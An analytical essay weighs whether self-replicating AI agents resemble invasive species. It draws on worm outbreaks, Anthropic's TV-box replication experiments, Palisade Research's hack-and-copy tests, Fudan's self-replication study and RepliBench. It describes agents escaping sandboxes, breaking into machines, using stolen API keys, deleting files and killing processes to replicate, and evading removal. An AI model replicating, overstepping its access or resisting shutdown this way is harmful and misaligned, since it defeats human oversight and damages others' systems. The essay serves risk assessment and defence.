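# Where the Invasive Species Analogy Breaks Down for Self-Replicating AI Agents

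## What the comparison claims and how to test it

An invasive species is an organism that people have moved outside its native range and that sustains itself, spreads and does harm in the new place. A self-replicating AI agent is an AI system that sets up new running copies of itself, or of an equivalent agent, without a person doing it. Several writers on AI risk have compared the two, and the comparison drew more attention in 2026, after agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

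Comparing self-replicating AI agents to invasive species can affect how people respond to them. Ecologists have a long record of what happens when a population escapes, which populations die out, and when it becomes too late to remove one, and anyone who accepts the comparison will be inclined to take advice from that record. If AI agents differ from plants and animals in a way that matters to that advice, it could lead people to relax about a population that is about to grow beyond their control, or to give up on one that they could simply switch off.

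### The stages of an invasion

In Undark's *Invasion Metaphors in Conservation Biology Pose Real-World Risk*, Laura Meyerson, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Biological Invasions*, defines an invasive species as one that people introduce from outside its native range and that then establishes, spreads and has impacts. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard account of this process. It merged two earlier descriptions: botanists had mostly described an invasion as a series of barriers that a plant must get past, while zoologists had described a series of stages that an animal passes through. The intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES has since adopted the merged framework in its glossary entry on *invasion stages*.

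The merged account has four stages. In transport, people carry individuals over a geographical barrier such as an ocean. In introduction, those individuals escape from captivity or cultivation, though many species are never confined and arrive loose, for instance in ballast water. In establishment, they survive and reproduce until the population sustains itself. In spread, their descendants move away from the point of arrival into places that resemble it less and less, so the population has to establish itself repeatedly under new conditions.

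The budgerigar, a small Australian parrot, has reached different points along this path in different countries. In Britain it is a common cage bird. Some escape now and then but soon die, so the species reaches introduction there but fails at survival. On Tresco, in the Isles of Scilly, a free-flying flock lived and bred between 1972 and 1975, but apparently only because people supplied food and shelter. Blackburn and colleagues place that flock short of establishment because the birds reproduced but the population did not sustain itself. In Florida budgerigars got much further, growing in number and spreading quite widely before declining for reasons that nobody has identified. None of these budgerigar populations reached the end of the path. The black wattle, an Australian tree, did, and it is now highly invasive over large parts of South Africa.

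The Tresco birds show that establishment is a property of a population, not of an individual, and this matters for AI. Every bird may be healthy and some may raise chicks, yet the population can still be shrinking because deaths exceed births over the long run. One successful reproduction therefore proves little, and most species never become invaders. After an introduction fails, a later one of the same species to the same place may still succeed, as happened with starlings in New York.

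Blackburn and colleagues deliberately left harm out of their framework, whereas the Convention on Biological Diversity and American federal law include it in their definitions of invasive species. People who call AI agents invasive have harm in mind, so the wider, legal sense is the relevant one. But harm can occur without an established population. A single fox that reached Garden Island, off Western Australia, had an impact without being part of a population there. An AI agent could likewise do serious damage on somebody's servers without founding a population, and such an incident would be evidence about harm but not about establishment.

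### What a self-replicating AI agent consists of

A working AI agent needs weights, a harness and a machine to run on. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. The machine needs a suitable processor, enough memory and a supply of electricity, because a model produces output only while a processor is computing with its weights, which engineers call inference.

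For this reason, Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count only active systems that can help add more. Copying a weights file, taking over a machine or restarting a process adds nothing to the population until a new agent is running and able to help add others. A controlling agent and its subagents count as one member if they act as one system. The population grows only when additions outpace losses, which is the Tresco problem again.

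There are three ways for such a population to gain a member.

An agent can replicate by copying weights. It transfers its own weights from its developer's servers, or downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are publicly available), onto a machine it has rented or hacked, then installs a harness and starts the new copy. This is the closest equivalent to biological reproduction. It is also the most demanding method, because the agent has to transfer the weights to a machine powerful enough to run them.

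AI companies sell access to their models over the internet, and each customer has a secret key that the company uses to identify whom to bill. An agent with a stolen key can run more instances on the company's own servers at the customer's expense, without moving the model's weights. This method is weak because the company that owns the model also hosts it and can cancel the key.

A population of AI agents can also grow by recruiting agents that are already running for somebody else. Crawley and Tanaka cite the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as an example. The population doesn't need to acquire weights or a machine in this case, because the recruit brings both. Budgerigars can't spread this way, because they can't turn birds of other species into budgerigars.

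The safety literature defines self-replication in different ways. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent deploying a complete working replica of its weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines without supervision. An agent that started a hundred instances with a stolen key would not meet that definition, even though the population would have grown by a hundred. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) define autonomous replication to include earning the money to pay for machines and adapting to security measures, which the first definition does not require. So whether it is correct to say that AI can replicate may depend on which definition the speaker is using.

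Agents can now copy themselves in tests. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) reported this in March 2025. That September, Grey and Segerie still judged that models could not robustly deploy working copies of themselves, and named realistic security as one of the remaining obstacles. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, 2026) reported that models had broken into test machines and copied themselves there. There is less evidence from outside tests. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Techdirt, 2026) counted three major incidents by early September in which agents got out of their closed environments, and *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (ABC News, 2026) described agents reaching the internet and, in at least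 one case, coordinating there. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) said that agents had broken into other people's systems and out of their own, but that full escape remained hypothetical. At the end of that month, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported a warning from the AI company Anthropic that self-replicating AI would arrive soon. In terms of the budgerigar comparison, agents have bred in captivity and escaped several times, but as of December 2026 nobody has publicly documented a wild population.

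### Who draws the comparison, and for what

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Fox News Digital that "in the long run, AIs could be thought of as an invasive species" (reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project, 2023). He was talking about the labour market. He expected companies to hand more and more work to AI systems because those that did not would lose out to competitors, and he expected people to be displaced as a result. In this argument, managers choose to bring the AI systems in, so the systems do not need to copy themselves or escape anyone's control.

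Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (TIME, 1 September), worried instead about an AI escape. Perrigo took the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that one might be coming, and used invasive species to explain the risks. This use of the comparison is much closer to the biology, since it concerns a population getting loose.

The phrase appears a third time in coverage of a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that could undergo Darwinian evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, published the paper in PNAS in April 2026. TechRadar covered it in *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, but the phrase appears only in the headline, not in the article's text. The press release, HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, does not contain it either.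 Its comparisons are with bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics, pests that become resistant to pesticides, the rabies virus and the breeding of domestic animals. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), their July response to a critic, the researchers used diseases that jump from animals to people as the comparison. The phrase "invasive species" therefore most likely came from whoever wrote the TechRadar headline. Supercar Blondie's *Scientists warn AI could become capable of Darwinian evolution* nevertheless attributed the comparison to the researchers.

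The distinction matters because the two comparisons support different conclusions, and a reader who mistakes the resistance argument for an invasion argument will look for the wrong evidence. Antibiotic resistance arises through selection. Antibiotics kill most of the bacteria, the survivors pass on whatever saved them, and the next dose works less well. Müller and colleagues use this to argue that any imperfect control over AI reproduction will favour the systems that evade it. A species, however, can invade without evolving. It needs a way in, a place where it can live, and time before anyone removes it.

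The invasion argument proper, the one that Perrigo's comparison invites, can be set out in four claims:

- Some active copies come to run beyond the control of the people who launched the agent.
- Those copies make good their own losses, with no need of further escapes.
- They spread to machines that belong to many different owners.
- From then on nobody can find and remove them all at a bearable cost, so the effort should go into preventing the escape.

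The first three claims follow introduction, establishment and spread. The last comes from the management side of the framework, where Blackburn and colleagues match prevention to the early stages of an invasion and, as it advances, eradication, then containment and mitigation. Some AI researchers reach the same conclusion without mentioning species. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that there is "no single off switch" once an agent has left its original machines and begun to replicate, and Grey and Segerie write of a point of no return. Crawley and Tanaka also borrow from ecology, but they use a growth equation that yields a critical population size and do not appeal to invasive species. Whether the comparison adds any support to the conclusion depends on how well the argument transfers from invasive species to AI agents.

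### When a difference matters

Software differs from a parrot in many ways, but most of them are irrelevant to the analogy. The philosopher Mary Hesse gave an account of which differences matter in 1966, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains it along with later criticism.

An argument from analogy uses known similarities between a source, here biological invasions, and a target, here self-replicating AI agents, to conclude that the target plausibly shares a further feature of the source. The economist John Maynard Keynes supplied the vocabulary for such arguments in 1921, and Hesse took it up. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities. Both kinds of population can multiply, both lose members, and both can turn up where nobody wants them. The negative analogy is the set of known differences, such as that one population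 consists of organisms and the other of running programs. The neutral analogy is whatever is true of the source but still undecided for the target. It currently includes the impossibility of removing an established population. It also includes the tendency of most introductions to fail, which people who use the comparison as a warning seldom mention.

Hesse held that an argument of this sort fails if the target lacks a property essential to the source. Her example was the theory of heat conduction, which developed from an analogy with a flowing fluid. A difference in temperature drives heat along a bar much as a difference in pressure drives water along a pipe, and the equations have the same form. But the amount of fluid stays the same as it flows, while physicists discovered that heat is not conserved in this way, because friction produces it. Anyone who had inferred from the behaviour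 of water that the total quantity of heat in the world never changes was therefore wrong.

Hesse thought an essential difference between the two cases was fatal to the whole analogy, which seems too strict. An engineer who only wants to know how fast heat crosses a wall can still use the equation that also describes flow through a pipe. The encyclopedia entry makes the same objection with an example from geometry. Rectangles and boxes differ even in their number of dimensions, but a square has the largest area of any rectangle with the same perimeter, and this is a good reason to conjecture that a cube has the largest volume of any box with the same surface area. What counts as essential depends on what one is trying to infer. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore starts with why the conclusion holds in the source, identifies the features that explanation relies on, and asks whether the target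 is known to lack any of them. He calls such a lack a critical disanalogy.

A difference between AI agents and invasive species matters only if the inference being tested depends on the feature that differs.

The definition of an invasive species requires that people moved it, whereas an AI agent has no native range to be moved from. This difference does not weaken the invasion argument. Hoffmann and Courchamp (2016) argue that species that reach new places naturally, such as on the wind, go through the same introduction, establishment and spread as species that people move, because both face the same barriers of survival, reproduction and dispersal. They call the way a species arrived "inconsequential" for understanding the process. The same reasoning applies to software, because the explanation of why an established population persists does not depend on how it got there. Hoffmann and Courchamp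 add that human transport lets more individuals and more species arrive, so the manner of transport would matter for an inference about the number of arrivals, which ecologists call propagule pressure.

A fatal difference between the two cases removes the analogy's support for a conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. For example, a single male budgerigar that escapes from a house in Florida cannot found a population, however long it lives, because it needs a mate. Software does not need a mate, so the bird's failure is no reason to think that one escaped AI agent is nothing to worry about. The agent might still fail for many other reasons.

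Some differences between AI agents and invasive animals may remove a reason for alarm, while others, such as an agent not needing a mate, remove a reason for comfort. There are also differences of degree, where the agent has more of the relevant feature than any animal does. Carlyn Zwarenstein, writing in Undark about comparisons between invasive species and human migrants, warns against analogies that stretch too far or focus on irrelevant features. With AI agents, there is also a danger of dismissing a comparison because of an irrelevant difference.

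### Five differences and the cases that test them

Five differences look as though they might affect the invasion argument. Each has a concrete case that bears on it.

- How copies are made. Animals have to grow up before they can breed, while a program can copy itself as fast as machines and networks allow. The argument for eradicating an invader early assumes that there is an early period long enough to act in. The Slammer worm, a tiny program that raced across the internet in 2003, shows how short that period can be, and Anthropic's experiments with TV boxes help to show whether something as bulky as an AI agent could match it.

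- Whether spread is planned. A seed lands where the wind drops it. An AI agent can look over the machines within reach, choose one and work out how to get in, which might undo any forecast that relies on invaders meeting barriers blindly. Palisade Research's experiment, in which models had to do the hacking as well as the copying, is the test here.

- What the copies live on. Black wattle needs soil, water and sun, and nobody can cancel those. AI agents need processors and electricity that people own, meter and pay for. On this point they may resemble the Tresco budgerigars more than any successful invader. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, has analysed whether a rogue population could keep itself supplied.

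- Whether they can hide. Plenty of animals are hard to find, but none of them knows that a survey is under way. The case is the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, which involved real agents and real defenders.

- The fact that people built them. Natural selection shaped the invaders that ecologists study, whereas developers train AI systems and decide which ones to keep. If that makes AI agents more like livestock than like wild animals, the argument may have the wrong starting point. Maarten Boudry takes roughly this view in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and Müller and colleagues dispute how much comfort it offers.

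## Copying speed: the Slammer worm and Anthropic's TV-box experiments

The need to grow up and eat holds back any animal population, and AI agents seem to face similar limits, even though copying a file takes seconds and the copy is complete as soon as it exists and needs no food. The limits are a generation time, meaning the delay between the start of one active copy and the start of the next, and a metabolism, meaning the resources a copy uses to stay active. Without them, a new population would stay small for only a few minutes, too short a time for anyone to remove it.

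Something close to this has already happened with a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help.

### Slammer and Conficker

Shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm began to infect computers running Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the outbreak in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 percent of the machines it could infect. At the time, they put the total at 75,000 machines or more and said that faults in the worm's random-number generator made a firmer count difficult. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had taken 37 minutes to double, according to IT World Canada's *Slammer was fastest spreading worm yet*.

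Slammer spread fast mostly because it was small. The whole worm, which did nothing except spread, was 376 bytes long and fit in a single packet, the smallest unit in which the internet carries data. An infected machine sent these packets to random addresses without waiting for answers, so only its processor and network connection limited the rate. After about three minutes, the infected machines were together trying some 55 million addresses a second. A vulnerable machine that received the packet started sending its own straight away, because it had nothing to install or work out first.

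Slammer also ran out of new machines to infect almost at once. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, explains that worms that pick addresses at random grow exponentially only at the start, because more and more of their attempts then land on machines that are already infected or immune. Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, which at 8.5 seconds each is a little over two minutes. So Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines about as fast as its doubling rate allowed. Human defenders played no part in stopping the early growth. But the worm existed only in a computer's working memory, so an owner could remove it by patching the software and restarting the machine.

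Conficker spread more slowly than Slammer and lasted far longer. It appeared in November 2008 and infected unpatched Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before. Estimates from early 2009 range from several million to 15 million infected machines. The worm generated a new list of domain names every day, and its creators used them to send it orders. In February 2009, Microsoft, other companies and the organizations that administer domain names formed a working group to register or block those names first. The creators responded with a version that could choose from 50,000 names a day. The group kept blocking them, and the creators eventually abandoned the worm.

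Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten studied the clean-up in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) and found nearly a million machines still infected after six years. They could see no effect from the centres that several countries had set up to help people clean their computers.

Conficker is better evidence than Slammer for the last claim of the invasion argument, that nobody can remove an established population at a bearable cost. Defenders could locate the infected machines, because those machines kept contacting addresses the defenders had taken over, but they could not make a million owners clean them. A self-copying population can therefore outlast a well-organised removal campaign without copying itself quickly, if it runs on machines that nobody maintains.

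### What Anthropic tested

An AI agent has much more data to copy than either worm. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied how well agents could copy themselves on cheap household electronics. Zhou and Freeman (2026) published the results on 12 October in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They report three separate sets of experiments, and no single experiment showed a small model copying itself from device to device.

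In one experiment, the researchers tested whether such hardware could run a capable model at all. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which connect a television to the internet, for about $55 each. They used the boxes to run a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that no single box had enough memory to hold the model, so each ran a small piece of it. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 18 words a minute, since a token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word.

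Another experiment tested whether an agent could get a model running on an unfamiliar device. The agent used Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, and succeeded on 8 of the 9 types of hardware. It installed a different model, Llama3.1-8B, according to *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a summary by the security company Red Code. Agents could leave notes for later agents. The share of installations that worked rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. Advice from Anthropic's much stronger Opus 4.8 made no measurable difference.

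The remaining experiment tested the whole cycle on a closed network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The researchers planted an AI worm on one machine, and it had to find the others, copy itself across and set up a working model on each. Among the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai managed this, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 is larger than the models meant for household devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when they had to do the steps in sequence.

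So the models that fit on cheap devices could not complete the cycle, and the open model that completed it was too big for those devices. Zhou and Freeman expect that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026, and small replicators "may be possible soon after". They call the date a rough estimate, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

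The researchers also say that their success rates are an upper bound, because they had left a way into the imitation devices that required no login. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run it. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the researchers as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

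Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, thought even this was too generous. He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the targets were open. In his view, the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not support its headline.

His three facts are right, but they are not equally important. The instruction to spread matters to whether an agent would do this unprompted. It matters very little to speed, and someone who wanted to release an AI worm would give the same instruction. It matters more that the agent didn't have to break in, because breaking in would take time and would sometimes fail. But *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes a 27-billion-parameter model that completed the whole chain, including the break-ins, though on virtual machines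 rather than household gadgets.

The separate server seems the most serious limitation, though it is missing from Kurtzer's list as Nolan reports it. Crawley and Tanaka count a machine as part of the population only when it runs an agent that can help add others. The eight machines ran a model, but the agent doing the planning ran on the separate server, and the spread would have stopped without it. Likewise, an agent built on Qwen that installs Llama has completed a large part of reproduction, but it has not produced another agent like itself. The experiments are best read as measurements of parts of a life cycle, but they are still the most useful evidence on how long that cycle would take on cheap hardware.

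### Why a copy takes days

Zhou and Freeman estimate that a replicator on household devices would have a doubling time of days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports the underlying copying time as a day or more per copy. Red Code gives the most detailed figures, with 28 to 51 hours to prepare devices with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter Gemma.

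Transferring the model file takes too long for AI agents to double in number every few seconds, but it accounts for only a small part of the 28 hours. Engineers shrink a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. At four bits, or half a byte, a 9-billion-parameter model takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, some twelve million times the size of Slammer. A home connection that sends ten megabits a second would move that file in an hour.

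Most of the delay probably comes from thinking. Slammer required no reasoning, but an agent on an unfamiliar device has to read the device's output, try something, read the error message and try again, and each step uses tokens. At 0.39 tokens a second, an agent can process about 100,000 tokens in 71 hours and about 210,000 in 150 hours. A fiddly installation can easily use that many. The speed of the TV boxes is therefore enough to produce delays of that size, whether or not Anthropic calculated its estimate this way.

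A smaller model would run faster but might not be capable enough. Saxton tried this at home in October with a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, on the small computer that runs his lights. The file was 768 megabytes, and the model wrote about 13 tokens a second, more than thirty times as fast as the TV boxes. At that speed, 100,000 tokens take about two hours. But the model passed only six of eight simple checks. Asked to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it produced the command when it should have refused. Saxton thought the 4-billion-parameter version would probably have done better, but it needed 3.6 gigabytes of memory and the computer had only 3 free. One evening's test on one board is weak evidence, but it fits Anthropic's results, in which the models small enough for the hardware were the ones that lost track of the task.

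An AI agent on cheap devices therefore has a generation time closer to a fast-breeding insect's than to a computer worm's. But the agent's generation time depends mainly on the machine it runs on, whereas an organism's depends mainly on its body. Warm, rich water speeds up a weed's growth, but only within limits. On a datacentre processor that produced 50 tokens a second, an unremarkable speed, the same 100,000 tokens would take about half an hour. "A doubling time of days" therefore describes a population on TV boxes. It would not be a reliable guide after an escape onto powerful servers, where the limit would more likely be how many such machines the agents could get and keep.

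### How long a population stays small

A doubling time is easier to judge when converted into the time available for a response. Suppose a population starts with ten active copies, every copy survives, and there is always another machine to occupy. Growing to a million copies is a 100,000-fold increase, which takes about 16.6 doublings whatever the population consists of. The table splits that growth at a thousand copies, a guess at when somebody might notice.

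| Population | Doubling time | From 10 to 1,000 | From 1,000 to a million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 56 seconds | 85 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 4 hours | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| AI agents on household devices | 3 days | 20 days | 30 days | 50 days |
| A fast water weed | 2 weeks | 93 days | 140 days | 233 days |

The three-day figure for AI agents is an illustrative value for "days". The two-week figure for the weed is often given for water hyacinth in good growing conditions. This floating South American plant has choked lakes on several continents. None of the rows is a forecast, because Slammer could never have reached a million before running out of vulnerable machines, and a real AI population would lose copies as it grew.

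With Slammer, anyone who noticed the outbreak at a thousand machines had less than a minute and a half to respond, so only defences already in place could have worked. With AI agents on household devices, defenders would have about a month, which is far less time than the weed allows but enough to do a great deal. Faster copying therefore mostly shortens the deadline for early removal rather than making it pointless.

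Failed attempts would push the deadline back. If 45 percent of copying attempts succeed, as with the first generation of installations, the population grows by 45 percent in each round and takes nearly two rounds to double. At 84 percent, it takes little more than one. A population whose members learn from earlier attempts would therefore grow faster over time, and defenders who relied on its growth rate in the first weeks would overestimate how much time they had.

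A month helps defenders only if they use it. To hold steady a population that doubles every three days, they have to remove about a fifth of all copies every day, compared with about 5 percent for the water weed. Ordinary clean-up can be much slower. Even using the highest estimate of 15 million Conficker infections, the number fell to a million over six years, or by roughly an eighth of one percent a day, and some of that decline came from people throwing old computers away. If AI agents had been spreading on those machines, clean-up at that rate would have been more than a hundred times too slow.

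The comparison is a little unfair to the defenders, because nobody was in a hurry once Conficker's creators had abandoned it, and internet providers can do more than ask people to clean their computers. Stanciuc reports that providers could spot the large transfers a spreading model would make between devices with no ordinary reason to exchange data, and could then quarantine the customers concerned. A provider that did this automatically might well manage a fifth a day. But it would need to have the system ready beforehand, and off-brand TV boxes are likely to be neglected. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one controller), has already taken over more than two million devices, most of them off-brand TV boxes.

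### What a copy costs to run, and what it costs to keep

Any copy of an AI agent that is doing something uses energy, so it is wrong to say that software has no metabolism. While Saxton's small model was answering questions, the board it ran on warmed from 54 to 68 degrees. If each of Anthropic's TV boxes draws five watts, which is plausible for such a device, then the fifteen needed to run one copy draw 75 watts. An adult human body at rest uses about 80. Running the boxes for a day would take about 1.8 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly 30 American cents at household prices, and their owners would pay for it without knowing.

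The copy gets little computing power for this energy. Stanciuc reports that a network the size of Kimwolf would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which AI companies install by the thousand. One chip therefore matches about 50,000 hijacked devices. If every copy needs fifteen boxes, Kimwolf's two million boxes could hold about 130,000 copies, and the million copies in the table would require a botnet more than seven times as large. Each copy would also be fragile. Every box holds a different piece of the model, so a household unplugging its box would presumably stop the whole copy unless another box held a duplicate of that piece.

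The main difference from animals is that an animal dies if it stops eating, while an agent that loses power leaves its files behind and carries on if the device restarts the program when the power returns. At a typical cloud storage price of about two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the 4.5 gigabytes of a small model that isn't running costs about nine cents a month.

Plants offer a closer parallel. Black wattle seeds can lie in the soil for decades, which is one reason why cutting down the trees does not get rid of the species. Stored weights are a kind of seed bank, but a seed sprouts by itself when conditions suit it, whereas a stored copy of a model is harmless until a running program or a person starts it. However, weights do not decay, and for an open-weight model the seed bank is a public website. Zhou and Freeman note that an AI worm could download its weights again from such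 a site instead of carrying them along. Defenders might therefore shut down every active copy and still have no prospect of removing the model from the world. They could achieve something more like clearing a lake of weed in a country where any shop sells the plant, and the lake would stay clear only if people kept watching it.

### What a new copy starts with

Young animals must mature before they can breed, but a new copy of an AI agent needs no such period, as intuition about software suggests. Saxton's model gave its first answer 3.5 seconds after he started it. An AI agent's whole generation time goes into preparing a place for the new copy, which can do whatever its parent could do as soon as it runs. When an AI population doubles, the number of agents that can replicate doubles too, whereas newly hatched budgerigars cannot breed for months.

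Biologists who find a new population of a slow-maturing species may have a breeding season or more before the young start to reproduce. People trying to contain AI agents don't get that delay, because every active copy can be working on the next one. But an animal can raise several young at once, while an agent thinking at eighteen words a minute can probably make only one copy at a time.

A new copy can also inherit everything its parent has learned. A bird that learns to open a feeder can at best show its chicks, and only some of them will learn how. An AI model's trained skills are in its weights, so every copy has all of them. What an agent learns later doesn't change the weights, but the agent can record it in notes that travel with the copy. The rise from 45 to 84 percent in Anthropic's installation experiment shows how much such notes can help. Advice from the more capable Opus 4.8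 did not help, which may mean that the agents lacked experience with those particular devices rather than general ability. If so, an established population would have an advantage over a newly escaped agent because of its experience, even if both used the same model.

Invasive species also often do better after some generations in a new place. They improve through selection, as the individuals that cope badly leave fewer descendants. This takes many generations, while an agent's notes can help the very next copy.

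### The record of computer worms

Worms have spread on the internet since 1988 without overrunning it. Slammer infected nearly every machine it could, then became a nuisance that people cleared up. Conficker infected millions of machines and then dwindled. So far, such programs have spread through machines that shared some weakness and then stalled. This long record includes many worms released by people who were trying hard to make them spread, and it seems a better guide to self-copying software than any plant or bird. On this view, the alarm in the invasion argument is based on the wrong evidence.

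The usual reply is that those worms could not adapt. Each had a fixed method of entry and fixed instructions, so a single fix or filter worked against every copy. Zhou and Freeman write that an AI worm "could also figure out unfamiliar devices on its own". Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that contrasts AI worms with Mirai, a worm that took over household devices in 2016. According to that report, an AI worm could pose a much higher threat because it could tailor both its attack and what it installs to each target.

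The evidence supports only part of the reply. Success on 8 of 9 types of hardware shows that a small model can adapt an installation to an unfamiliar device. The experiments did not test whether it can adapt to a defender, because the researchers had left access open and nobody was trying to remove the agent.

Worms could also adapt to some extent, with human help. Conficker could not change itself, but its developers released new versions in response to the working group's actions. Even so, it did not take over the internet. To do that, an AI worm would have to adapt better than Conficker's developers did, or keep adapting for longer. The second seems easier to imagine. Conficker stopped changing when its developers lost interest, and the million machines still infected in 2015 were running a program that nobody was improving. Leaving those machines infected for six years would have been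 much more dangerous if each had held part of an agent that could keep adapting.

An AI agent's size makes it harder to spread. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security expert Watkins points out that copying a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network". Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. This objection is strong for the largest models but weaker for a 4.5-gigabyte file, which is about as much as a household downloads to watch a film or two. A 376-byte worm can spread across the internet before anyone responds, but it can do only one thing. A program that can adapt by working out what to do next is, for now, millions of times larger and needs days to make each copy on cheap devices.

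The history of worms is therefore good reason to doubt that an AI population would spread across the internet in an afternoon. It is weaker evidence that such a population would then fade away, since the worms faded partly because they, or the people behind them, stopped responding.

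## Planned spread: Palisade Research's hacking and copying experiment

Slammer found its victims by generating random addresses, and many species spread in much the same way. A dandelion releases its seeds to the wind, and most land on tarmac, in deep shade or among established plants. Ships carry larvae across oceans in their ballast water and empty many of them into harbours that are too cold or not salty enough. Such species rely on large numbers to offset these losses, which is why ecologists pay so much attention to how many individuals arrive. Animals can be more selective about where they settle, but a budgerigar that starves in an English winter can't warn the next one to escape. An AI agent can learn from a failed break-in straight away and leave notes to warn later copies, so the failure rate of species that spread at random may be a poor guide to its chances.

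### What learning from failure is worth

If each arrival independently has the same chance p of founding a population, the chance that all n arrivals fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With five arrivals and a 5 percent chance for each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23 percent.

If lessons from each failure add five percentage points to the next attempt's chance of success, the five attempts have chances of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent. All five fail with probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75, or about 44 percent, so at least one succeeds about 56 percent of the time. Blind arrivals, whose chance stays at 5 percent, would need about sixteen attempts to do as well.

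These numbers are only an illustration, and they leave out a difference that may matter more than learning. Unlike a seed that lands on rock and dies, an agent that fails to break into a machine is usually still running on the machine it started from and can try again. A single copy could therefore make all five attempts, or hundreds.

Defenders can also learn from failed attempts, so whether persistence helps an agent depends on whether anyone is watching. If each failure alerts somebody and lowers the next attempt's chance of success by one percentage point, from 5 percent on the first attempt to 1 percent on the fifth, the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 14 percent.

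### Tests in which someone opened the door

In early 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether agents could copy themselves to a machine they had permission to use. They built 32 agents, each on a different model, gave each one a passkey to a second machine and told it to replicate itself. Each agent had to work out the procedure alone, and the researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports that 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two each succeeded in seven.

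The Fudan agents handled obstacles in ways that no seed could. When the researchers filled the second machine's disk, an agent deleted files there to make room for itself, and it shut down other programs that occupied the network ports it needed. But the agents never had to break in, so the experiment tested only what they do once they have access to a machine.

The British government's AI Security Institute instead tested the skills needed for self-replication separately. Its *RepliBench*, also from 2025, has 20 families of tasks covering four skills: getting hold of a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there without humans regaining control. Models did well at renting servers, but they failed at faking the photographs and identity documents that financial companies ask new customers for, and they struggled to set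 up copies that would last.

*RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, reported that the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. This is a low bar, since by the formula above, a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of independent attempts passes it. But one success in ten may be enough for an agent that can retry freely.

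RepliBench is intended mainly to identify models that probably can't replicate because they fail an essential task. A model that passes every task separately might still fail to combine them.

### What Palisade's agents had to do

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, combined hacking and self-copying in one experiment. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published on 7 May 2026, describes the work. Each run began with an agent on one machine and a website on another. A single prompt told the agent to break into the second machine, find login details there and use them to install a working copy of a model and its harness. The agent had ordinary command-line tools and could run any command without asking permission. It knew the target's address but not its vulnerability.

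The targets were weak. The researchers built each website themselves and gave it one flaw of a kind that is common in real software and easy to exploit. None had a firewall, an alarm for intruders or a limit on repeated attempts. Each also stored login details for the whole machine in a place an intruder could find, which real websites rarely do.

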